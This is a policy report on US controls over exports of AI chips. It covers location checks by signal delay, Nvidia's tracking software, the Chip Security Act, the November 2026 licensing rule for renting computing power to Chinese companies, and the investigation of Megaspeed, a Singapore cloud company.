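Most smugglers would find it easier to keep the chip off the internet. A diverted chip will therefore usually stop responding rather than respond from Shenzhen, but chips that have broken down or are sitting in a storeroom do the same. A regulator can still learn something from the timing, since chips normally fail a few at a time. If all 1,024 chips of one owner stopped responding in the same week, an inspector would have a good reason to visit.

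### The CSET comparison

CSET's study of September 2026 compared pings with the other ways of locating chips. It assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, according to *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with Jacob Feldgoise, one of the study's three authors. The methods were physical inspections, inspections by mail and by video, inventory software and three kinds of geolocation. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria.

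Satellite positioning, the most familiar kind of geolocation, works poorly in data centres. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that GPS signals are too weak to get through the walls and are easy to fake. A second kind infers a chip's location from the networks it connects to, but this is weak evidence. In October 2026, the security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips through monitoring pages that their operators had left open to the internet. The pages had Chinese internet addresses, but Lava warned that the traffic could have passed through China from hardware somewhere else, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026).

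The CSET researchers compared the two methods that qualified, physical inspections and pings, by simulating more than 10 million scenarios and estimating how many diverted chips each would find for the money. Inspections did not find more chips per dollar than pings in any scenario, but all the scenarios come from one model. CSET recommends that BIS first let companies choose their own method and impose one only after a testing period, which suggests that the researchers do not consider the simulations conclusive.

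CSET describes the cost of location verification as "feasible but non-trivial". An earlier paper, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, estimated that a purely software system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. That estimate looks low. The CSET study gives a range of 39 to 500 landmark servers, according to R Street Institute. For 500 servers, $1 million is $2,000 each, which might rent a basic machine for a few years but would not pay anyone to guard it or to investigate alarms.

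The cost also depends on where the chip does its signing. According to R Street Institute's summary of the study, signing in software is cheapest and least secure. Dedicated circuits are the most secure, but manufacturers cannot add them to chips already sold. CSET prefers firmware, the low-level code that runs a chip's basic functions, as a compromise.

The study's main organisational proposal is that a single body should know where each chip is supposed to be and report any chip that is elsewhere, even after several resales. This body could be BIS, the chip's designer or a trusted third party. Otherwise the duty would pass from seller to seller along with the chip, and a reseller in Kuala Lumpur would have little reason to keep checking chips it no longer owned. CSET would have a BIS-certified third party run the landmark servers and collect the reports, to avoid conflicts of interest such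 as a chip designer gathering evidence against its own customers.

CSET expects such a system to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs. Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody can know how much smuggling those costs would deter. Although CSET recommends the method, it also says that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention.

### Nvidia's own software

Signal delay can be used to check the location of chips already on the market. Delay-based checks have worked in demonstrations on Nvidia H100s, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*. By December 2025, Nvidia had privately demonstrated its own version. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* describes it as an optional update that estimates a chip's location from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers.

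Nvidia announced the software, Fleet Intelligence, that month as a tool for managing data centres and made it generally available in May 2026. Customers installed it themselves, and it could not switch a chip off. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs saw little value in it against smuggling, since an operator could decline to take part.

Declining has since become harder. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in South-East Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, which brings preferred access to chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which relays the report, adds that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer who uses the software. On 30 November Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for all companies outside the United States that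 specialise in renting out AI chips, known as neoclouds.

The announcement came a day before the first of several congressional hearings on Nvidia's export compliance. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave no start date and did not explain how it would verify locations during an audit. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the company named no penalty for refusing, though it promised physical inspections after delivery.

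Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 chips. Even if all were B200s, at about two and a half H100-equivalents each, they would make up less than 2 per cent of the world total in January 2026.

The software also offers less protection for the chips in many of the smuggling cases. TecnoAndroid reports that it monitors the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but provides cryptographic proof of identity only for the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The demonstrations on H100s suggest that this is a limit of the software and that Nvidia could extend the proof to older chips.

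How far a delay measurement can be trusted also depends on which machine does the timing. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), relaying a report in The Register, describes software that collects network delays along with temperature and power readings, signs them with the chip's built-in certificate and sends them to Nvidia. If a program on the operator's machine does the timing, the signature shows which chip sent the figures, but a dishonest operator might have altered them before they were signed. This problem does not arise when a landmark server times the reply itself.

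Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another solution, in which a security processor on the chip measures its distance from trusted servers and authenticates their messages. Without authentication, an operator could fake the chip's location by putting an imitation server in the next rack.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of location check. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced it in the House of Representatives on 15 May (Mulligan, *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026 (El Español, *A la caza del chip de IA*, 2026).

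The committee's version of the Chip Security Act allows methods other than pings. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its definition of a "chip security mechanism", which can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits at the approved site. The Commerce Department would decide which to require. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists attestations by the company among the options. An attestation is a company's own statement and could be falsified, since some of the people in the smuggling cases allegedly forged much more elaborate documents.

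Rehman, who has no legal training, compares the deadlines with those in the original bill:

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Security mechanisms on exported chips | 180 days after enactment | One year |
| Rule on reporting failed checks and tampering | 180 days | One year |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years |
| Requiring the stronger mechanisms | Mandatory if appropriate | Optional, within two years of the assessment |

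If the Act became law in December 2026 on these terms, exporters might not need any mechanism until December 2027, or a stronger one until late 2030. The requirement applies when a company exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so it appears not to cover chips that are already in foreign data centres and stay there.

The reporting rule deals better with chips that do not respond. Companies would have to tell BIS if, after a reasonable time for repairs, a mechanism still could not confirm that a chip had not been diverted, so an operator could not avoid a report just by unplugging the network cable.

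The committee's text also allows, but does not require, the Commerce Department to keep a record of every exported chip's location and end user. Such a registry is important because a ping shows only where a chip could be, and BIS must also know where the chip should be to recognise that it has been diverted. IAPS therefore recommended combining delay checks with a central registry.

The bill's best chance of passing is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding it and other chip measures on 3 December 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported that his was the last approval the negotiators needed and that the chip bills had changed little. As of 4 December,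 Congress had not yet published the final text or voted on it, so the deadlines above may change.

Eastland describes the measure as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring. CSET judged that inventory tools were not secure enough. If the final text allows them, the measure's effect will depend largely on whether the Commerce Department accepts this weaker option.

### Feasibility and security

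The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the idea in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment, according to Newsroom America.

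Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account of a private conversation needs some support. Nvidia's decision about two weeks later to require foreign neoclouds to use much the same kind of software provides it. The association still has a point about testing, because it represents many companies besides Nvidia and a trial on 100,000 chips with willing owners is an easy one. But the word "infeasible" is now hard to defend in the case of Nvidia, the market leader.

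The security objection is more serious. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, writing about the 2025 version, points out that American hospitals, banks and military agencies use the same chips. A flaw in the tracking function could expose their locations or give an attacker a way in. The R Street Institute adds that the chip's keys are stored in a protected area meant to shield data from the rest of the machine, and that opening a network path to that area would defeat its purpose.

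Some of that risk exists already because, as the Heritage Foundation notes, advanced chips can prove their identity to a distant computer, and cloud customers rely on this to know what hardware they have rented. A ping needs little more than a signature on a random number, which contains none of the user's data. But new code that answers outside messages could still contain mistakes, and a mistake in firmware would affect every chip that runs it. It would be sensible to require an independent review of the code before any mandate.

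R Street Institute warns that an attacker could also flood the landmark servers with traffic until they stopped working. This would cause many missing replies and false alarms. It would not make a chip in China reply any faster, but the confusion might help a smuggler.

Opponents often compare location checks to the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read messages. A researcher found a serious flaw in it within a year, and hardly anyone used it. The comparison is a fair warning about official assurances, but a ping gives only a rough distance, not access to the contents of conversations as Clipper did.

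Kill switches would be a closer parallel, but the two sides cite different parts of the bill. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy cites a section of the 2025 Senate version that directed officials to study ways to modify illegally acquired chips. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes a clause stating that nothing in it requires a mechanism "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The bill could order a study without requiring a kill switch, although critics may reasonably suspect that the study would lead to one.

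Foster plans to propose a stricter measure in 2027, under which a chip would need a licence to operate. A related idea from the research organisation RAND is offline licensing, in which each licence lets a chip do a set amount of processing before the owner has to renew it. A smuggler could defeat a ping by disconnecting the chip, but without a new licence the chip would eventually stop working. An honest hospital's chips would also stop working if the licensing system failed, so the security objection is much stronger for licensing than for pings.

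### A correct location and an unknown user

Even if every chip in the Johor cluster responded within 4 milliseconds every day, the software company in Shenzhen could still be using all 1,024 of them, since the response times would be the same if the tenant were a Malaysian university.

Opponents of tracking stress this point. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, for example, argues that a chip's location means something only in context. That is a good reason not to expect a ping to enforce the remote-access rule of November 2026, but it doesn't justify rejecting pings as a check on smuggling, where the question is which country the chip is in.

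Better location checks may make renting more attractive. A Chinese company that finds it harder to smuggle servers into China can still try to rent them abroad. Evidence of such rentals is in contracts, payments and login records.

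## Finding out who uses an offshore data centre

A company needs only a contract with a provider and a login to use chips abroad. Its engineers send code and data to the provider's servers over an encrypted connection, start the training run from their own desks and download the finished model. Even a very large model is a file that fits on a hard drive. Because the chips stay in the data centre, there is no shipment for customs officers to inspect.

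The training data can be larger than the model. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal described Chinese engineers who flew with suitcases full of hard drives to Malaysia, where their employer had rented about 300 servers.

An official who wants to know who is using the chips usually has to ask the company that rents them out.

### Why renting was generally lawful

Until November 2026, American rules restricted where AI chips could be sent much more than who could use them remotely. An exporter needed a licence to ship them to about 40 countries, or to a company anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in a restricted country, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia were not among the 40, so a Malaysian company with a Malaysian parent could buy H100s without a licence. It could then rent them to a firm in Shenzhen, which BIS's advice on computing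 capacity, described earlier, appeared to allow.

In May 2025 BIS published a policy statement on supplying chips to cloud providers that train AI models for companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. As Mondaq explains, BIS said this raised a red flag that the work might serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A red flag does not ban the sale, but the seller must find out more before going ahead. That year BIS also said it would not enforce the part of the AI Diffusion Rule that would have limited China's access to these training services.

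National Law Review links these rules to the sudden rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand into the top ten importers of AI chips, far above what their economies would suggest. It adds that smuggling probably accounts for some of those imports, but that Chinese companies had little reason to smuggle chips they could apparently rent.

### Indosat and INF Tech

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal traced one such arrangement from the chip designer to the user. Nvidia sold chips to Aivres, the Californian server maker with links to Inspur. Aivres sold 32 racks of servers to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telephone company, for about $100 million. Each rack held 72 Blackwell-generation chips, for a total of about 2,300. Indosat's customer for the computing power was INF Tech, an AI start-up in Shanghai.

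The Journal reported that the racks are in Indonesia and that INF Tech uses them remotely, though some secondary accounts put them in China. Shipping them to Shanghai without a licence would have been diversion, but the Journal treated the arrangement it described as lawful under the rules of the time. INF Tech told the newspaper that it does no military research and complies with US export controls.

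Aivres's sales records would correctly show an Indonesian buyer, Indosat, which knew about the tenant in Shanghai. But a seller could reasonably have asked who would use the servers, because a telephone company that spends $100 million on AI servers probably has a tenant in mind.

### ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent

China's largest technology companies rent much more computing power. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest language models in South-East Asian data centres. A month later it reported that Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, had gained access through an intermediary to most of about 15,000 Blackwell chips from Datasection, a Japanese company. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal described plans for ByteDance to use about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia through a provider called Aolani Cloud.

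These reports describe contracts and plans, and they don't measure how much computing each company has done abroad. Alibaba's prepayments of about $4.2 billion, described earlier, don't measure this either, since they may cover several years and machines that nobody has installed yet.

Before the new rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027, and 7 per cent from smuggled chips (The Business Times, *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit*, 2026).

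### The threshold in the November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, but says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. The rule's main provision is a new section of the export regulations, 744.24. An exporter now needs a licence to send AI chips to a data centre outside the United States if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to or for companies from restricted countries. A company counts if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of those countries. They include China, Russia, Iran and Cambodia, but Katten describes the rule as aimed primarily at China. BIS will decide applications case by case.

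This report has so far put the threshold at about 750 H100s. National Law Review's more exact figure of 15,832 TPP per H100 raises that to 758. With newer chips, 334 B200s or 223 B300s are enough to exceed the threshold.

National Law Review puts a rack of 72 Blackwell chips at 2,592,000 TPP. If Indosat's racks were of this type, as the number of chips suggests, they total

32 × 2,592,000 = 82,944,000 TPP,

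equal to about 5,240 H100s. Five of the 32 racks would have been enough to exceed the threshold.

| Chips | Total TPP | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 758 H100s | 12.0 million | Just above |
| The imagined Johor cluster, 1,024 H100s | 16.2 million | 1.4 times |
| Indosat's 32 racks | 82.9 million | 6.9 times |
| ByteDance's reported plan, 36,000 B200s | 1,296 million | 108 times |

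A company with less computing power than the threshold can still do research and train models some way behind the leaders. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links but the same peak speed for this kind of work. At that rate, 758 H100s would need about five months, and Indosat's racks about three weeks. V3 was close to the best models of its day, but the best models of late 2026 take far more computing.

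This limit is still lower than the allowance in the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have let a customer buy 26,900,000 TPP of chips a year without a licence. But the older limit applied to purchases, while the new one applies to what restricted companies can use.

### Linked sites and indirect customers

The rule adds up the computing power at "linked data centres", so an operator cannot stay below the threshold just by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings. *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) describes linked data centres as sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. If two sites each have 500 H100s for the same Shenzhen company, each site has 7.9 million TPP. If the sites are linked, the total is 15.8 million and the rule applies.

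The definition is less clear about the scattered training described earlier, since the sites might belong to unrelated providers. A provider can add up what a customer rents across its own sites, but it usually doesn't know what the same customer rents from a competitor.

The rule also covers customers that pass on the benefit of the computing, such as the Dublin firm in the earlier example that trains a model for a company in Shenzhen. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, it extends to customers that only help train such a company's models or provide models to it.

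The last of these categories could be very broad. Many software companies sell access to AI models, and some have Chinese customers. Under a literal reading, the rule might cover a European developer that runs its models on 1,000 rented H100s and sells a small subscription to a Chinese manufacturer. Counting all 1,000 chips as serving the manufacturer would be odd, and BIS could usefully explain how to count them.

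### Chips that are already installed

Most export controls apply when a chip moves, but under section 744.24 the owner or operator of a data centre may need a licence for chips that stay where they are. US export regulations treat a change in an item's use within a foreign country as a "transfer (in-country)". If a Malaysian company bought 2,000 H100s for local banks and later rents them all to a company in Shenzhen, BIS considers that a transfer even though the chips have not moved. The operator needs the licence whether or not it took part in the original import.

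Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a supplier who ships without a licence must warn the recipient that the recipient will need one to later provide that much computing power to restricted companies.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires providers that were already serving such customers to obtain a licence within 90 days if they wish to continue, or "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculates the deadline as 17 February 2027 and points out that applying by then is not enough. BIS's May 2026 guidance, by contrast, set no deadline for chips that were already installed.

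The threshold for these existing providers is uncertain because the provision does not define "significant volume of compute power". WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means 12,000,000 TPP here too. If INF Tech still rents all of Indosat's racks, Indosat is so far above that figure that the ambiguity hardly matters.

### The exclusion for recommender systems

Computing power used only for a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that chooses the next TikTok video, needs no licence. BIS considers these systems less dangerous than general AI models. The exclusion helps social media companies and online shops, which need many chips for this work.

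Under the definition WilmerHale quotes, a system qualifies for the exclusion only if it is "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest things to users. A system that also writes advertisements or generates videos does not qualify. Anyone relying on the exclusion must report the arrangement to BIS through an online form, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

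This will be hard to check because the same chips can rank videos one day and train a language model the next, and a provider that rents out whole machines does not usually look at the programs running on them. The provider could ask the customer to run the recommender on separate servers and let an auditor examine the software. Otherwise, BIS would depend largely on what the customer has told the provider.

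### The older test and the five countries

BIS also used the new rule to explain its claim that section 744.23, as worded in 2023, already covered renting. According to Holland & Knight, BIS applies that section to a data centre whose exclusive or primary remote user, with more than half of the total computing power, is a company from a restricted country. It advises companies that violated the section under this interpretation to report themselves voluntarily.

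The two tests can give different results. In the table, each data centre is outside China and rents some of its H100s to a single Chinese company.

| H100s at the site | Rented to the Chinese company | Above 12,000,000 TPP? | More than half the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | No | Yes |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | Yes | Yes |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | Yes | No |
| 10,000 | 700 | No | No |

Under the old section, the smallest of these rentals could be a problem while one more than ten times as large is not. On BIS's reading, the sale to Indosat would also have needed a licence if INF Tech was going to use more than half of the data centre's computing power, but BIS did not publish that reading until November 2026.

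Under a third requirement, exporters now need a licence to send AI chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS will consider how well each country controls its own exports and works with American enforcement, according to a second article in National Law Review (2026). Recipients headquartered in the United States, or with an American ultimate parent, are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. According to Holland & Knight, a separate requirement applies to the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for pre-approved companies.

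The exemption for American cloud companies lets them bring chips to Johor without a destination licence, but WilmerHale notes that section 744.24 has no exception for them if they rent more than the threshold to a Chinese company.

Data centres inside the United States are a more surprising gap. National Law Review explains that chips in Virginia have not been exported, so the rule as written does not stop a Chinese company from renting them. The gap may be less worrying than it looks, because American authorities can at least inspect such a data centre and subpoena its records.

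### What a provider can learn about a customer

Exporters now have to collect evidence of a foreign data centre's know-your-customer checks. If the operator refuses to provide it and the exporter doesn't resolve the refusal, BIS treats the exporter as knowing about a forbidden use. In practice, the operator has to do the checks and the exporter has to judge whether they were adequate.

A provider starts with the customer's legal name, address and method of payment, and can ask for the ownership papers described earlier. Customers large enough to matter are seldom anonymous. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, renting 758 H100s costs about $13 million a year. A customer spending that much will usually negotiate a contract and talk to the provider's engineers, and the provider can afford to send someone to the customer's office.

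Once the customer is using the chips, the provider can see how many are running, for how long, how they are connected and how much data goes in and out. This information helps distinguish training from other work. A training run tends to keep a large group of tightly connected chips busy for weeks, while a service that answers users' questions is busier when the users are awake.

Login records show the internet addresses from which people connect, but these are weak evidence of nationality. An engineer in Shenzhen may connect through the company's Singapore office, and a Malaysian customer may employ a contractor in China. Working hours don't help much either, since Shenzhen, Singapore and Kuala Lumpur are in the same time zone. Holidays are slightly better evidence. If nearly all the administrators of a supposedly Malaysian account stop logging in during the first week of October, when China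 has its National Day holiday, the provider has a reason to ask who they are.

How much more a provider can see depends on what it sells. If it rents out whole machines, the tenant controls all the software and can hide its files from the provider by encrypting them. If the provider runs the software that schedules the customer's jobs, it also sees the names and sizes of those jobs. If it sells answers from a finished model, it receives the customer's questions. Privacy law and customer contracts may forbid the provider to read those questions, and a customer check should rarely require reading them, since the customer's identity and ownership are usually enough to apply the rule.

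### Resellers and divided accounts

Providers often sell capacity to a reseller, which divides it among its own customers. The provider then sees one account using many chips and may know nothing about those customers. It can require the reseller to disclose the larger ones, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not give the provider this right.

A provider may also know more about its customer than its paperwork shows. In the case of the engineers with the hard drives, the Wall Street Journal reported that the Malaysian data centre had asked the Chinese company to work through a local company. The Chinese company registered one with Malaysian directors and an offshore parent. The customer list would then have shown a Malaysian name, although the data centre knew who was paying for the servers. An exporter should therefore ask who approached the provider, who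 negotiated and who pays, as well as whose name is on the contract.

Separate accounts can also hide a customer's size. Suppose three companies each rent 300 H100s from the same provider. Each has about 4.7 million TPP, well below the threshold, but together they have 14.2 million. The provider should add up their totals if they have the same Chinese ultimate parent, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds the rule unclear on whether to do so if they are unrelated Chinese companies.

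A provider can look for signs that separate accounts belong together, such as the same source of payment, the same administrators or large transfers of data between them. The best clue may be how their chips are connected, because training one large model efficiently requires chips on the same fast network. Three supposedly unrelated tenants that ask for neighbouring racks with fast links between them are probably working on the same project.

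None of this helps when a customer divides its work among several providers. Banks face a similar problem with people who open accounts at different branches, and governments deal with it by requiring banks to report to a central office. Cloud providers have no equivalent office, and most would be reluctant to tell competitors who their customers are.

### From bank checks to the Remote Access Security Act

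Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) that providers check their customers as banks do. The US government would set a threshold of computing power high enough to exempt most customers. Providers would verify the identity of customers above it, keep records and report high-risk customers. Egan and Heim expected officials to change the threshold as the technology developed, and to seek similar rules abroad so that customers could not avoid the rules by switching countries.

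Controlling access to computing power could be more precise than controlling chip sales. A government that allows a chip to be sold has little control over what happens to it afterwards, but a provider can limit how much computing power a customer gets and cut off access at any time.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a narrower rule for American cloud providers and their foreign resellers. They would have had to verify the identities of foreign customers and their beneficial owners, and to report foreign customers that trained large AI models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The department had not finalized the rule when the Biden administration left office. The rule would not have covered a case like Indosat's, because the provider there was Indonesian and owned the machines.

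BIS later added customer checks to its conditions for selling H200s to China. Its January 2026 rule requires the Chinese recipient to have "rigorous" procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026). BIS can therefore be as concerned about who uses an approved chip in Shanghai as about who uses one in Johor, but in China it relies on the buyer to do the checking.

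Congress has considered changing the law. The Remote Access Security Act, introduced by Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, would let BIS control remote access to a chip as it controls exports. BIS would still have to write the rules, so the bill alone would not ban any particular rental. Lawler told Congress that controls on physical exports did not apply to remote access, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* (2026). The House passed the bill in January 2026 by what Li, in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, calls an overwhelming majority, but as of 18 November it had not become law. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

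The bill is awkward for BIS because, as WilmerHale points out, BIS had supported it, apparently believing it needed new powers, and then issued the rule without them. BIS can answer that it is regulating chips and how people use them, which existing law covers, and not cloud services as such. This answer is stronger when somebody ships new chips to a data centre that will serve a Chinese company than when a foreign operator changes tenants years after the chips arrived, and a court might treat the two situations differently.

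Another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, mainly concerns congressional review of chip sales to China. It would also make it easier for trusted American companies to send chips to data centres they control abroad, if they met security conditions. Both this provision and the American exemption in the November rule are based on the assumption that an American operator will be easier to supervise than a local one. This is plausible because American courts have jurisdiction over its managers and records.

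### Whether renting weakens the controls

Supporters of allowing some rentals argue that a rented chip is easier to control than a smuggled one. It is at a known address, the provider has records of its use, and officials can have the customer cut off if they become worried. They add that the customer remains dependent on American technology and has less reason to buy from Huawei. Investors seem to take this last point seriously. The day after BIS announced the rule, shares in SMIC, the Chinese chip manufacturer, rose by as much as 9 per cent, which The Business Times attributes to bets on greater demand for Chinese chips.

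Lawler's side replies that China gets the computing power either way. He says the cloud gives China "a real tool to sidestep" the controls. If the aim is to stop Chinese companies from training the most advanced models, it makes little difference that the chips are in Malaysia.

The argument about dependence is much stronger for running models than for training them. A company that serves millions of users from rented chips needs them every day, so the threat to cut it off is serious. A company that is training a model needs the chips only until it has finished. It can then download the model and run it on other chips, and cutting off its account will not get the model back. The November rule uses the same threshold for both, but BIS could consider the difference when it reviews individual licences.

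The argument about visibility was also weaker before the rule than its supporters sometimes implied, because Indosat could see who was using its machines but BIS had no regular way of finding out. The rule should give exporters and BIS more of this information. But if BIS refuses nearly every application, Chinese customers will have a strong reason to hide behind other names, and the records will become less reliable. BIS would learn more by approving some well-documented rentals on condition that the provider reports on them.

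A ban could also increase smuggling. If Chinese companies lost all the rented computing in the Institute for Progress forecast, which is nearly a third of China's total, and replaced a tenth of it with smuggled chips, smuggling would rise from 7 to about 10 per cent of China's original total, an increase of nearly half. Chinese companies would still have much less computing power than before. The tenth is only an assumption, and the real figure depends on how many more chips smugglers could obtain.

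### The objections abroad

China objects to the whole rule. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, called it economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that the United States was applying its law to dealings between other countries (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). The complaint about jurisdiction has some substance, since a Malaysian company may need American permission to accept a Chinese tenant in Malaysia. The United States justifies this on the grounds that the chips were sold subject to American rules, which sellers must now point out to buyers.

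The host countries' more immediate worries are financial. Malaysia has recorded 385.7 billion ringgit of data-centre investment since 2021, and Thailand had attracted about $22.6 billion by February 2026, according to International Business Times' *China Threatens Retaliation* (2026). On 17 November shares in MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, two Malaysian companies exposed to the data-centre business, fell by nearly 20 per cent. Shares in YTL Power, Nvidia's partner in Malaysia, fell by almost 10 per cent. Singapore began talks with American officials to keep advanced technology available to legitimate companies. Local operators in these countries now have to wait for a licence that American competitors nearby do not need.

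Cloud companies had objected to the 2024 proposal through their trade associations, arguing that it would be expensive and would drive foreign customers to providers in other countries. The November rule partly addresses the second objection, because it applies to foreign providers that use American chips. But it increases the cost of complying, because operators now have to measure how much computing each restricted customer uses across all linked sites and investigate their customers' customers.

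Morrison Foerster suggests that the industry use the public comment period, which runs until 19 January 2027, to challenge the threshold and the method of adding up capacity. Providers with existing Chinese tenants cannot wait for BIS to reply, because the rule already applies and their licences are due four weeks after comments close.

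## The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, is one of the providers with a large Chinese tenant. It rented computing power to Alibaba, and by November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware through its affiliates. American officials have been investigating since 2024 whether some of its chips went to China. They have not charged the company, which denies wrongdoing. Officials and reporters have only partial answers about who owns Megaspeed, who runs it, where its chips are and who uses them.

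### The owners and Alice Huang

Megaspeed split from the offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese games company, in 2023. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist* quotes Bloomberg's description of the company as a "once-obscure spinoff" that became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in South-East Asia.

C4ADS's $4.6 billion import total starts in 2022, a year before the spin-off, so it probably includes purchases by a predecessor. This fits an account in The Information, relayed by Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links*. Nvidia reportedly introduced Alibaba to a businesswoman named Alice Huang in 2022, before the United States restricted chip sales to China that October. Alibaba was to rent Nvidia hardware through her cloud business, while a separate company, which later became Megaspeed, owned the machines.

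Megaspeed once belonged to a Chinese company, but that does not make it Chinese under US export rules. Its direct parent is now Swiftdata, another Singapore company. C4ADS found that Swiftdata's beneficial owners "may" have ties to China. Even proof of such ties might not settle the matter, because the licence requirement depends on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. If a Chinese citizen personally owned a holding company managed from Singapore, an exporter could argue that the ultimate parent was Singaporean.

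Alice Huang was a director and managing director of Megaspeed only from March to November 2023, according to The Straits Times, but American agents interviewed her as its chief executive in June 2025. Anyone who looked up the company's current directors in 2024 would not have found her name.

The Singapore government has since said that she was chief executive, chairman and one of the main controllers. HK01 (2026), a Hong Kong news site, reports that the police gave her a stern warning after concluding that she had deliberately supplied false information to play down her role. The police did not have enough evidence that she had made false statements about buying servers. Singapore has barred her from entering the country while it investigates Megaspeed and six other people. Megaspeed says that she left the company on 30 August 2025.

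### A gap of 50,000 processors

Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference is at least 50,000 processors, or 37 per cent of the imports.

Dividing $4.6 billion by 136,000 gives about $34,000 per processor. The H100 servers in the Lui case cost about $35,000 per chip, so the import count is plausible. At $34,000 each, the 50,000 processors would be worth $1.7 billion, more than three times the value of the servers that prosecutors say went to China over a few weeks in the Supermicro case. But nobody has shown that these processors went to China, and several other explanations are possible.

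| Possible explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| They arrived after Nvidia's count | Delivery records with later dates |
| They were in storage, or at sites Nvidia did not visit | The servers themselves, with matching serial numbers |
| Customs records counted some servers twice as they moved between affiliates in different countries | The same serial numbers on two import declarations |
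| Megaspeed lawfully sold them to other companies in the region | Invoices, and the servers at the buyers' sites |
| Somebody diverted them to China | Export records, or the serial numbers turning up in China |

None of the innocent explanations easily accounts for the whole gap. Double counting would do so only if 50,000 of the 86,000 processors had crossed a second border. Late arrival is possible, but Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, so any large deliveries long after that would need explaining. Storing that many servers would be expensive. A combination is easier to believe. For example, 20,000 processors could have been in storage, 15,000 counted twice and 15,000 resold.

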